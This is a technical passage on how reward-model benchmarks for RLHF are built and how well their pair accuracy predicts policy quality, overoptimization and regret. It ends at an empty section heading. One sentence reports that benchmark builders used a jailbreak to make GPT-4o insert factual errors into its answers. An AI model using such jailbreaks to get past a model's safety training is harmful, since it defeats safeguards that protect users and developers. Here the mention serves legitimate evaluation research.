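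The other half are code pairs, which avoid this problem. The rejected program is a buggy version of the correct one, and often only one or two tokens differ, so both responses have the same style.

### What a ceiling does to a ranking

The wide margins in Chat made good reward models hard to tell apart. The ten open models with the highest overall scores in 2024 scored between 96.6% and 99.4% on Chat, a range of ten pairs out of 358. The standard deviation of those ten scores is 0.9 percentage points, while the score of a single model with a true accuracy of 97.7% would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across random sets of 358 pairs. If the models make their mistakes on different pairs, chance could produce most of the differences between them.

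A ceiling also weakens correlations. Across the same ten models, the Chat score correlates at only 0.13 with the Chat Hard score, which ranges from 50.7% to 76.8%. The Chat scores hardly vary, and much of their variation may be noise, so the low correlation doesn't show that the two parts test unrelated skills. For the same reason, a subset on which every candidate scores 90–95% will usually correlate weakly with anything else, including the quality of the policies that developers train.

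Easy pairs can still expose a badly broken reward model. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat can serve as a reward model through the probabilities it assigns to responses. It scored 85.5% on Reasoning but only 62.3% on the easy Chat pairs, a weakness that the harder pairs alone would not have revealed.

### Small margins and misleading style

The pairs in Chat Hard are hard for different reasons. In 37 of the 456 pairs, GPT-4 rated one response 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6, so the margin is small. The checkers noted that these pairs mostly differed in style, such as length, and accepted the label if there was some reason for it.

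Another 319 pairs come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, an older test of model judges. In these pairs, the rejected response is often fluent and well written but answers a slightly different request. The true margin is wide, since the user didn't get what they asked for, but the difference isn't visible in the style, which may even make the wrong response look better.

A reward model that does well on one of these difficulties may do badly on the other. Starling-RM-34B ranked 91.9% of the small-margin MT Bench pairs correctly but only 31.3% of the largest adversarial group, in which the rejected response answers a closely related instruction. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 67.6% and 83.6% on the same two groups. Because adversarial pairs make up 70% of Chat Hard, its average score mainly measures how well a model ranks down responses that look good but miss the request.

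An accuracy far below 50% helps to tell the two difficulties apart. If a reward model's errors are random, a small margin can only lower its accuracy towards 50%. To score 31%, the model must be responding to something that consistently leads it to prefer the worse response.

In Safety, the right style of response depends on the prompt. In 490 pairs, the prompt is dangerous and the chosen response is a refusal or another harmless reply. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous (as "how do I kill a process in Linux?" would), so the chosen response is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. A reward model that always favoured the more cautious response would therefore score 66%. UltraRM-13B came close to following the opposite rule, getting 94.8% of the pairs with harmless prompts right but 18% of one group with dangerous ones. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, either rule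 would have scored 50%.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of balance to style in general. They began with one correct and one incorrect response to each prompt, both usually from GPT-4o, though some unsafe responses came from an uncensored model. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each response so that it existed in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt.

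| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In an easy pair the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in a hard pair the incorrect one does. A reward model that scored responses only on how elaborate their style was would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong, and would be at chance on the rest. Its average would be 50%, so a preference for style can't inflate the overall score. But the average can hide a large gap between accuracy on easy and hard pairs, as three of the 2024 results show.

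| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The last two have almost the same average, but one strongly prefers elaborate responses and the other slightly prefers plain ones.

The normal error model lets us estimate roughly how much style counts compared with content. The Skywork model's 74.7% on same-style pairs corresponds to a content advantage of 0.67 standard deviations of the error. Its easy score corresponds to 1.23 and its hard score to −0.09, so a helpful style adds about 0.56 and a misleading one subtracts about 0.75. Style therefore had about as much influence as correctness. This estimate ignores differences between subjects. The same model scored only 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs and 30.7%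 on hard code pairs.

The correct and incorrect responses aren't perfectly matched in length either. In the chat domain, the detailed incorrect responses averaged 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, and the Markdown versions differed by a similar proportion. So even in a "normal" chat pair, the wrong response tends to be somewhat longer. In mathematics, the average lengths are nearly equal.

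### Two responses from the same model

When both responses come from one model, a reward model can't succeed by recognising which response came from the stronger model. JudgeBench, another benchmark from 2024, takes both responses in each pair from a single strong model. Liu and colleagues did the same for mathematics and code. They sampled several GPT-4o responses to each prompt, checked them against a known answer or with test programs, and kept one right and one wrong response. They had to drop any prompt that GPT-4o always or never solved, which left 228 of 984 code prompts.

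Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used this method on a larger scale in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, takes prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from one of four models, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct or GPT-4o-mini. To measure pair accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so the pairs are on-policy for that model. They probably resemble another policy's own pairs more than a GPT-4 Turbo response matched with an Alpaca one does.

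Frick and colleagues dropped every prompt whose 32 responses were all right or all wrong, because no reward model could select a better answer there. With some exceptions, they also dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct. They reasoned that prompts above 90% were too easy, and that below 10%, a correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess after nonsensical reasoning.

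The upper limit removes prompts where selecting among responses can help little. If a policy is right 95% of the time, even a perfect reward model can improve its accuracy by only 5 percentage points. But if a policy is right 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 32 responses is correct is $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81%, so a perfect reward model could raise accuracy from 5% to 81%. The lower limit therefore removes lucky guesses, but also some of the prompts where selection could help most.

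Scores on these pairs were much lower than on RewardBench. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the open models on RewardBench with 89.0% overall and 97.3% on Reasoning, averaged 61% on these pairs. The best reward model reached 69%, and a baseline that judged by verbosity got 46%. On the science questions, nearly every reward model and model judge scored between 53% and 63%. Pairs this hard can push most scores close to guessing, which may make the ranking as unreliable as it is when most scores are near the maximum.

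The benchmark also has 16,038 pairs labeled by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and vote on responses from two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues sampled the votes so that 20 strong models appeared about equally often, and they excluded ties from the accuracy calculation. They didn't select for a wide or narrow margin, so these pairs come closer to a random sample of real comparisons. However, each label is a single user's opinion, and many of the margins are probably small.

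### One correct response among several

A reward model used for best-of-N has to pick one response from a list, so some benchmarks test that directly. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses about 3,200 prompts, mostly from real users, and responses from 14 language models. GPT-4 Turbo named up to five features that a good response to each prompt should have, then rated every response from 1 to 5 by how many of those features it had. The researchers used these ratings to make more than 17,000 pairs and about 3,800 lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and the reward model must rank the winner above every loser.

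The reward models scored about 17.5 points lower on lists than on pairs. Some drop is inevitable, because each extra losing response is another chance to make a mistake. Random guessing also scores lower on lists. With two losing responses, a reward model that gives random scores ranks the winner first one time in three, while a model judge that decides each comparison by a coin toss favors the winner in both comparisons only one time in four. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found that model judges' scores fell more than those of ordinary reward models when they moved from pairs to lists.

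*RewardBench 2* uses lists of responses almost throughout. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the published table with an average of 84.1%.

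| Part | Prompts | Origin of the wrong responses | How the builders set the labels | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | natural mistakes and requested errors | agreement of two model judges | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | natural mistakes | a program checks the instruction | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | natural mistakes | majority vote of responses, then manual check | 77.6 |
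| Safety | 450 | natural and prompted | written criteria, then manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | answers to altered prompts | known from the method | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | written for the test | manual check | 81.2 |

The benchmark took its responses from 20 models, partly because its builders had found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own model family. In that test, many reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and those built on Llama tended to rank Llama's responses higher than other reward models did. If one family had produced most of the benchmark's correct responses, reward models built on that family would have had an advantage.

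For precise instruction following, however, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. If the instruction is to put an emoji after every sentence, it isn't obvious whether a poor essay with the emojis is better than an excellent one without them. Using a single model keeps the general quality similar, so the label depends on whether each response follows the instruction.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but this doesn't mean that the individual comparisons are that much harder. One reward model that the builders trained scored 88.9% on RewardBench and 72.6% on RewardBench 2. If it ranked each pair correctly 88.9% of the time and the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the correct response from four about 70% of the time. In the normal error model the figure is 76%, because the comparisons share the correct response,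 and an unduly low score for that response can spoil all three at once. So the longer lists could explain most or all of this model's fall. (A mixture of easy and hard pairs would make the effect somewhat smaller.)

The leading public reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The builders of RewardBench 2 also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for public reward models than for models they trained themselves. They suggest that developers may have tuned the public models to the original RewardBench.

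### Questions with several right answers

Most benchmarks assume that one response in each pair is better. The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where seven answers are equally good and many others are wrong. A reward model should put every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

The score combines two tests. The first is whether all the correct answers score higher than all the incorrect ones. The second is whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 2.0, green 1.4, blue 1.2 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.0. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap between blue and brown is 0.2 and the spread from red to blue is 0.8. A reward model that gave 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.5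 would pass both tests. Ordinary pair accuracy would be 100% for both models.

In reinforcement learning, the first reward model would push a policy towards always saying "red" more strongly than away from "brown". Ties is therefore one of the few tests here whose results depend on the sizes of score gaps, which Razin and colleagues found to matter for training. Reward models also rank differently on Ties: the overall leader scored 81.2%, while LMUnit, a model judge based on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 90.6%. Ties has only 102 prompts, so small differences may be noise.

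Tied scores are a related problem. When the builders asked model judges to rate responses from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several responses the same rating. The builders awarded half a point if the correct response tied for first with one other, a third if it tied with two, and a quarter if all four tied. A benchmark that counts every tie as an error would give the same judge a lower score.

### Induced errors and natural mistakes

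A builder can easily get a wrong response by asking a model to write one. For the chat prompts in RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct responses. In their example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead. One reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version with the same error 4.66.

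Because the label is clear and the two styles match, a pair like this cleanly tests whether a reward model detects a particular error. It also shows that a small difference in wording can make a large difference in quality. The method can fail, so people still had to confirm that the original was correct and that the new error was present, and fewer than 200 of 519 chat prompts passed.

Frick and colleagues object that synthetic errors give a biased picture of what mistakes look like and where they occur. A policy that doesn't know a fact may build a whole plausible argument on a false assumption, whereas a model asked to insert an error may change one name in an otherwise sound paragraph. During training, the reward model has to judge the errors the policy makes on its own.

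The Factuality part of *RewardBench 2* offers the best direct comparison of natural and induced errors. *RewardBench 2* sampled ordinary responses as well as responses from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labelled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the accurate one from each set of four, and the roughly 30% of cases where the two judges disagreed were discarded. In versions of the test built with different kinds of wrong response, natural mistakes were the hardest for reward models. This suggests that induced errors raise scores, but it doesn't show whether they change how reward models rank. The final test mixes natural and induced errors because natural mistakes alone would have supplied fewer prompts. Taking all four responses to a prompt from one model, instead of mixing models, made no clear difference to the difficulty, and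 scores under the two methods correlated above 0.85.

The best reward model already scores close to the maximum on Focus, which relies entirely on induced errors. A model slightly altered each prompt, and answers to the altered prompts served as the wrong responses. For example, one prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes its long-term environmental effects. The top score on Focus is 98.4%, compared with 66.3% on precise instruction following, where the mistakes are natural. The tasks also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the kind of error.

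### Benchmarks that control difficulty

If every response has a rating, a builder can choose the margin directly. Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points on the five-point scale. They also dropped the helpfulness prompts on which Vicuna 7B, a weak model, scored above 4, and the harmful prompts to which Mistral 7B gave a safe response.

Removing pairs with wide margins makes the labels more doubtful. When people judged 200 sampled pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the labels on 83.8% of the helpfulness pairs. It may judge more consistently than the annotators, or it may share some of GPT-4's preferences, but we can't tell which from pair accuracy alone.

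Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, kept pairs with close margins and pairs with wide margins, and recorded which were which. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, is for agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines or databases. Each item in a pair is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. The trajectories have between 2 and 64 turns, and a bad one may end with a convincing answer that contradicts what a tool returned.

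About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models, 22% have small edits by a language model, and 8% have errors that a program inserted. The edits change what the agent says but not the recorded tool calls or results. Three model judges rate each trajectory from 1 to 5, and its score is the median rating. The scores in a hard pair differ by 1 point, and those in an easy pair differ by at least 2. Wang and colleagues also balanced the pairs for length and included wrong trajectories whose style doesn't reveal that they are wrong.

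With such records, a developer can report accuracy separately for close and wide margins. But the close pairs passed a strict filter. Wang and colleagues sent strongly disputed ratings to a further review, discarded the cases that remained unclear, and kept a pair only if a separate judge preferred the same trajectory. Two human annotators then agreed well on a sample, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Because of this filtering, the hard pairs probably leave out many cases on which sensible judges would disagree, and a deployed reward model will have to score those too. All three kinds of evaluator they tested did much worse on long trajectories.

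Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, control style by changing the prompt. For each of 1,097 original prompts, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote four new prompts, each best suited to a different one of the responses. In a set about armed robbery, the terse, formal response best suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while the longer, casual one best suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

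Each response is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always prefers response A to response B is right when the prompt calls for A and wrong when it calls for B, so its pair accuracy is exactly 50%. It also picks the same one of the four responses every time, which is correct for one prompt in four. This design cancels out every preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, including the preferences for length and Markdown that the 3 × 3 grid in RM-Bench cancels out.

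The best of 24 reward models and judges ranked 70% of these pairs correctly and picked the right response from four 49% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, got 68% of the pairs right. It seems much better at recognising responses that are good in general than at recognising which good response suits a request. However, the new prompts describe the desired style in unusual detail, so the result may apply less to short, vague requests that leave the style open.

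## Experiments that change the pairs and keep the reward models fixed

Published benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so we can't tell by comparing two of them whether the prompts, the response sources, the margins or the scoring rule caused a difference in their results. Researchers can separate these causes with an experiment. They use each of several reward models to improve the same starting policy, and measure how good the improved policies are. Then they test the same reward models on several sets of pairs. The most useful set is the one on which accuracy best predicts which reward models produced good policies.

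Two detailed studies kept the reward models fixed and changed the pairs. Wen and colleagues trained ten closely related reward models and varied the pairs on general prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of building pairs in mathematics, using 14 very different public reward models.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold reward

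Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets and trained ten reward models on them, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward models differed only in the share of training labels flipped at random. The researchers used each model in turn as the gold reward and treated the other nine as imperfect copies of it. If model 3 is gold, the better response in a pair is the one model 3 scores higher, and model 7's accuracy is how often it agrees with model 3 on which response is better.

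Policy regret is the quality we lose by optimising a policy for the imperfect reward model instead of the gold one. To estimate it, Wen and colleagues improved the same starting policy $\pi_0$ with each of the two, using identical settings, and calculated the share of the possible gain that the imperfect model delivered:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{imperfect}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

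Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward. If optimising for gold raises $J$ from 2 to 5 and optimising for the imperfect model raises it from 2 to 4, the share is two thirds and the regret is the remaining third. In the results below, a positive correlation means that more accurate reward models caused less regret.

The policy was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers improved it with best-of-N (N = 1,280) and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Both methods used prompts from RewardBench.

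With the original RewardBench pairs, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and low regret was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Choosing the most accurate reward model was a fairly good way to find the best policy, but not a reliable one. One divided by the rank of the chosen model's policy, averaged over the ten gold rewards, was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Always choosing the best policy would give 1, always choosing the second best 0.5, and choosing at random from nine about 0.31.

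Part of the remaining gap would exist with any set of pairs. If models 3 and 7 agree on 80% of pairs, the accuracy is 80% whichever of them is gold. But the regret from optimising for model 7 when model 3 is gold can differ from the regret when the roles are swapped, and Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry between the two. One accuracy can't predict two different regrets, so the correlation can't be perfect here.

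The PPO figures are also quite unstable. When Wen and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy in an additional experiment, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 with a small one, 0.67 with a moderate one, and 0.63 with the largest. The main experiment also had no penalty, but its correlation was 0.61. A difference of a few hundredths between two sets of pairs is therefore weak evidence about PPO.

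### Responses from the policy or from another model

Wen and colleagues tested whether on-policy pairs predict regret better by building test sets in which every response came from one model. They resampled each test set 64 times, and the ± figures show how much the correlation varied.

| Source of both responses | Spearman, best-of-N | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, the policy itself | 0.644 ± 0.038 | 0.648 ± 0.047 |
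| Mistral-7B | 0.680 ± 0.042 | 0.580 ± 0.037 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 ± 0.030 | 0.603 ± 0.039 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 ± 0.035 | 0.527 ± 0.036 |
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

Sampling only from the policy did not consistently improve the correlation. It gave the highest correlation for PPO but the lowest for best-of-N. Most of the differences are no more than about twice the variation between resampled test sets. Wen and colleagues conclude that on-policy responses may not be necessary for a strong correlation.

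The best-of-N result doesn't contradict Sriraman and Block's theorem, which bounds the regret of best-of-N in terms of on-policy accuracy. The theorem gives a guarantee for one reward model, and doesn't imply that on-policy accuracy is the best way to rank several. At N = 1,280, it also guarantees nothing unless the reward model misranks fewer than about 1 in 1,280 on-policy pairs.

### Which range of quality to test

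The quality of the two responses seemed to matter more than their source. Wen and colleagues collected many responses to each prompt, sorted them by gold reward and divided them into bins. They then took the chosen response from one bin and the rejected response from another, using different combinations of bins.

The useful range of response quality depended on the optimisation method. Accuracy predicted regret best for best-of-N when the chosen response was middling and the rejected one was poor, and for PPO when the chosen response was good and the rejected one was middling. As a compromise, Wen and colleagues suggest pairing a response of average rank with another at a suitable distance from it.

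The PPO result fits the theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Policy-gradient training favours only responses with above-average rewards, so misranking two responses that both score below the policy's average usually matters little. One of the paper's more predictive versions of accuracy therefore does not count an error if the wrongly preferred response scores below that average. A test that compares good responses with middling ones similarly leaves out most of the harmless errors.

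The best-of-N result is harder to explain, because best-of-1,280 keeps only the highest-scoring response, so comparisons among the best responses should matter most. These ten reward models may rank good responses about equally well and differ mainly in how often they overrate a poor one. Pairs with a poor response would then show which reward models are likely to select one by mistake. Wen and colleagues attribute the contrast only to the two methods' different characteristics, so the middle-against-low rule may not hold for other groups of reward models.

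### Prompts that match the intended use

Wen and colleagues also varied the prompts. They measured accuracy and regret separately on five categories of RewardBench prompts, and compared every category's accuracy with every category's regret. The table shows how well accuracy on pairs from the same category predicted regret, and how well accuracy on pairs from the best of the other four categories did.

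| Regret measured on | Best-of-N: same category | Best-of-N: best other | PPO: same category | PPO: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (Chat Hard) | 0.35 | 0.61 (Safety) |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.66 (Safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (Safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (Safety) |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.34 (Chat Hard) | 0.15 | 0.31 (Safety) |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (Chat Hard) | 0.53 | 0.52 (Chat Hard) |

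For best-of-N, a developer who cares about mathematics clearly needs mathematics pairs, since no other category predicted mathematics results more than weakly. Matching the pairs to the task mattered less for code and hardly at all for safety. Chat pairs were poor predictors even for chat, but noise may explain much of this, since there are relatively few chat pairs and their correlations varied most between resampled test sets.

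Matching the category hardly helped with PPO. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, but PPO updates one set of weights on all prompts, so a reward model's mistakes on code can change how the policy answers a chat prompt. Wen and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

In another test, GPT-4o rephrased some of the validation prompts or replaced them with new prompts of the same kind. Rephrasing had little effect on the best-of-N correlation, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of changed prompts grew. So for PPO, it is safest to draw the validation prompts from the set the policy will train on.

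### More responses or more prompts

A builder with a limited budget can collect two responses to many prompts or several responses to fewer. Wen and colleagues first compared two responses per prompt with five (ten pairs), using the same prompts. With five, the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The variation between resampled test sets fell sharply, from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-N and from 0.047 to 0.018 for PPO.

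With five scored responses, one can also replace accuracy with a different statistic. The usual rank correlations did slightly better than accuracy, at about 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.68 for PPO. Chatterjee's ξ, a newer rank correlation, did best, at 0.677 and 0.688. Calibration error measures whether the gaps between scores, converted into probabilities by the Bradley–Terry formula, match how often the reward model is right. A reward model can be badly calibrated and still rank responses well, and calibration error did far worse than the other statistics, at 0.17 and 0.06.

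Five responses per prompt cost more than two, so a fairer comparison holds the total cost equal. Wen and colleagues made this comparison in two ways, which differ in what they assume costs money.

The first comparison held the total number of responses fixed. For example, 5,000 responses could be split into two for each of 2,500 prompts, making 2,500 pairs, or five for each of 1,000 prompts, making 10,000 pairs. More responses per prompt generally gave a higher correlation, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew and the correlation approached a ceiling. The earlier point that 600 pairs from 600 prompts carry more information than 600 pairs from 100 prompts still holds, because it assumes a fixed number of pairs. The comparison here applies when a program or a trusted model can label any number of pairs at almost no cost.

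When people do the labelling, each comparison costs money. Wen and colleagues simulated this with noisy annotators, who followed the Bradley–Terry formula and preferred the better of two responses about 88% of the time if their gold rewards differed by 1. A sorting algorithm decided which comparisons to request. Sorting saves labour, since about seven comparisons are enough to put five responses in order and so label all ten pairs, but one wrong answer can misplace a response in several pairs. At equal annotation cost, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-N, though with a small budget the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. For PPO there was no significant advantage. (A slide summary by Wen and colleagues recommends more responses at a fixed budget without this restriction, which goes further than their PPO results do.)

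### Related reward models make accuracy look better

In practice, developers rarely choose between reward models that differ only in the number of flipped labels. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the best-of-N experiment with two other groups of reward models. One contained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all trained on the same pairs. The other contained models trained on different amounts of the data, from one tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted regret much less well in the second group. Wen and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts regret better among models trained on the same data because those models are more alike.

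Another experiment compared public reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of the best-of-32 responses they selected for MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. GPT-4o graded the responses. More accurate reward models tended to select better responses, but models with similar accuracy could select responses of quite different quality.

Even in the main experiment, reward models with similar accuracy could behave differently under strong optimisation. Selecting from more responses hardly ever reduced the gold reward when it came from the model trained without flipped labels, but when it came from a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, it eventually fell for nearly every imperfect reward model. The normal error model can't produce this overoptimisation, because with independent normal errors, selecting from more responses never lowers the expected quality of the selected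 response.

### Mathematics pairs that misled developers

Kim and colleagues started from overoptimization. They had already found a problem with the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, each of which has a correct solution by a person and an incorrect one by a version of GPT-4. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a replacement, RewardMATH. For each math problem, it has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from the human one, and nine incorrect solutions from various models. A reward model has to score the correct solution above all nine.

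According to *AceMath* (2024), a report on a family of mathematics models, reward models scored over 95% on the RewardBench problems, but most scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH. As with RewardBench 2, the longer lists of responses explain some of this drop. A reward model with an independent 87.5% chance of winning each comparison would win all nine only 30% of the time.

The ranking of the reward models also changed, which is harder to explain by longer lists alone. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was among the best on RewardBench and Beaver-7b-v2.0 was the worst, but Beaver scored higher than Oasst on RewardMATH. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the quality of the resulting policies, while RewardBench scores showed almost no correlation.

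RewardMATH changed the style of the correct solution, the sources of the incorrect ones and the number of comparisons all at once. The 2025 study varied these separately.

### How to measure the degree of overoptimization

Kim and colleagues summarised each reward model's behaviour under best-of-N in one number, the degree of overoptimization, $\gamma$. They sampled 1,024 solutions from a policy for each of 500 problems from MATH500, a standard set of high-school competition problems. For increasing values of N, they selected the solution with the highest score from the reward model and recorded the average gold reward of the selected solutions. They then repeated this using the gold reward to select solutions. They plotted both sets of averages against the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of responses from the original policy.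 For best-of-N, the KL divergence is approximately $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or 5.93 at N = 1,024.

They fitted a curve of the form $x(\alpha-\beta x)$ to each set of results. If $f$ is the curve for the gold reward's picks and $g$ the curve for the reward model's picks, then

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the largest value of $x$ in the experiment. A reward model that always selects as well as the gold reward has $\gamma=0$, and one that brings no improvement at any N has $\gamma=1$.

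The name is slightly misleading because $\gamma$ measures the whole shortfall, not just a late decline. If $f(x)=40x$ and $g(x)=20x$, then $\gamma$ is 0.5 even though quality keeps rising. In effect, $\gamma$ is best-of-N regret averaged over many values of N.

Kim and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ with two gold rewards: a strong reward model and the correctness of the final answer. The results below use correctness. The 14 reward models were nine ordinary ones and five process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. The two policies were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a mathematics model.

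### What made a pair design predictive

For each of the 16 designs, Kim and colleagues calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ explained by a straight-line relationship with the test score. The table gives 12 of these values. "Beat all" gives the reward model credit only if every correct solution scores above every incorrect one, and "average" is pair accuracy over all combinations of a correct and an incorrect solution.

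| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | r², MetaMATH-Mistral | r², Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | unaligned GPT-4 | one pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| human | one from a random model | one pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| machine rewrite | unaligned GPT-4 | one pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| machine rewrite | Gemma 2 27B | one pair | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| machine rewrite | one from a random model | one pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
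| machine rewrite | GPT-4o, in three styles | beat all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| machine rewrite | three from random models | beat all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| machine rewrite | nine from random models | beat all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| machine rewrite | nine from random models | average | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, in three styles | GPT-4o, in three styles | average | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| three from random models | three from random models | beat all | 0.94 | 0.84 |
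| three from random models | three from random models | average | 0.89 | 0.71 |

**Format mismatch** weakened prediction the most. The RewardBench design, in the first row, predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine solutions 407, because people skip steps that models write out. With incorrect solutions from random models, replacing the human solution with a machine rewrite raised $r^2$ from 0.25 to 0.82. The rewrite was meant to keep the mathematical content the same, so the gain must come mainly from how the solution was written. Rewriting only the correct solution wasn't enough when the incorrect one came from the unaligned GPT-4 (a version without training on human feedback), whose solutions remained noticeably longer.

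The mismatch can make individual scores misleading. Oasst ranked 95.1% of the original pairs correctly but only 20.2% when a machine rewrite replaced the human solution, so it had probably been rewarding the shorter solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ranked only 66.4% of the original pairs correctly. Yet under best-of-64, the policy solved 52.8% of the problems with this model selecting and 26.2% with Oasst, the lowest figure of the 14.

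Taking the incorrect solutions from a mix of models also raised $r^2$. Kim and colleagues kept the machine rewrites as the correct solutions and took all the incorrect ones from a single model. They tried four models in turn, and $r^2$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. Drawing each incorrect solution from a randomly chosen model gave 0.82, and a second random draw gave the same result. A test with one source depends partly on luck, since the builder can't know in advance whether that source makes the kind of mistakes that separate good reward models from bad ones.

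Rewriting one solution in several styles didn't provide the same variety. Three incorrect solutions from random models gave 0.92, while one incorrect GPT-4o solution in three styles gave 0.21. The source models also differed, so style alone may not explain the whole difference. Using three styles on each side of the pair, as RM-Bench does, gave 0.41. RM-Bench is designed to test whether a reward model is biased towards elaborate style, and it can do that well without predicting best-of-N results in mathematics.

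**Number of comparisons.** Increasing the number of random incorrect solutions from one to three and then nine raised $r^2$ from 0.82 to 0.92 and 0.94, which is why Kim and colleagues recommend multiple comparisons. But most of the gain came from the stricter scoring rule, which requires the correct solution to beat all the incorrect ones. With nine incorrect solutions and ordinary pair accuracy, $r^2$ was only 0.85. The pattern is clearer for the Llama policy, where $r^2$ was 0.60 with one pair, 0.64 with nine pairs and averaging, and 0.80 with nine pairs and the "beat all" rule. The strict rule resembles best-of-N, where one overrated wrong solution is enough to spoil the selection.

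### The best predictor for best-of-N was not the best for PPO

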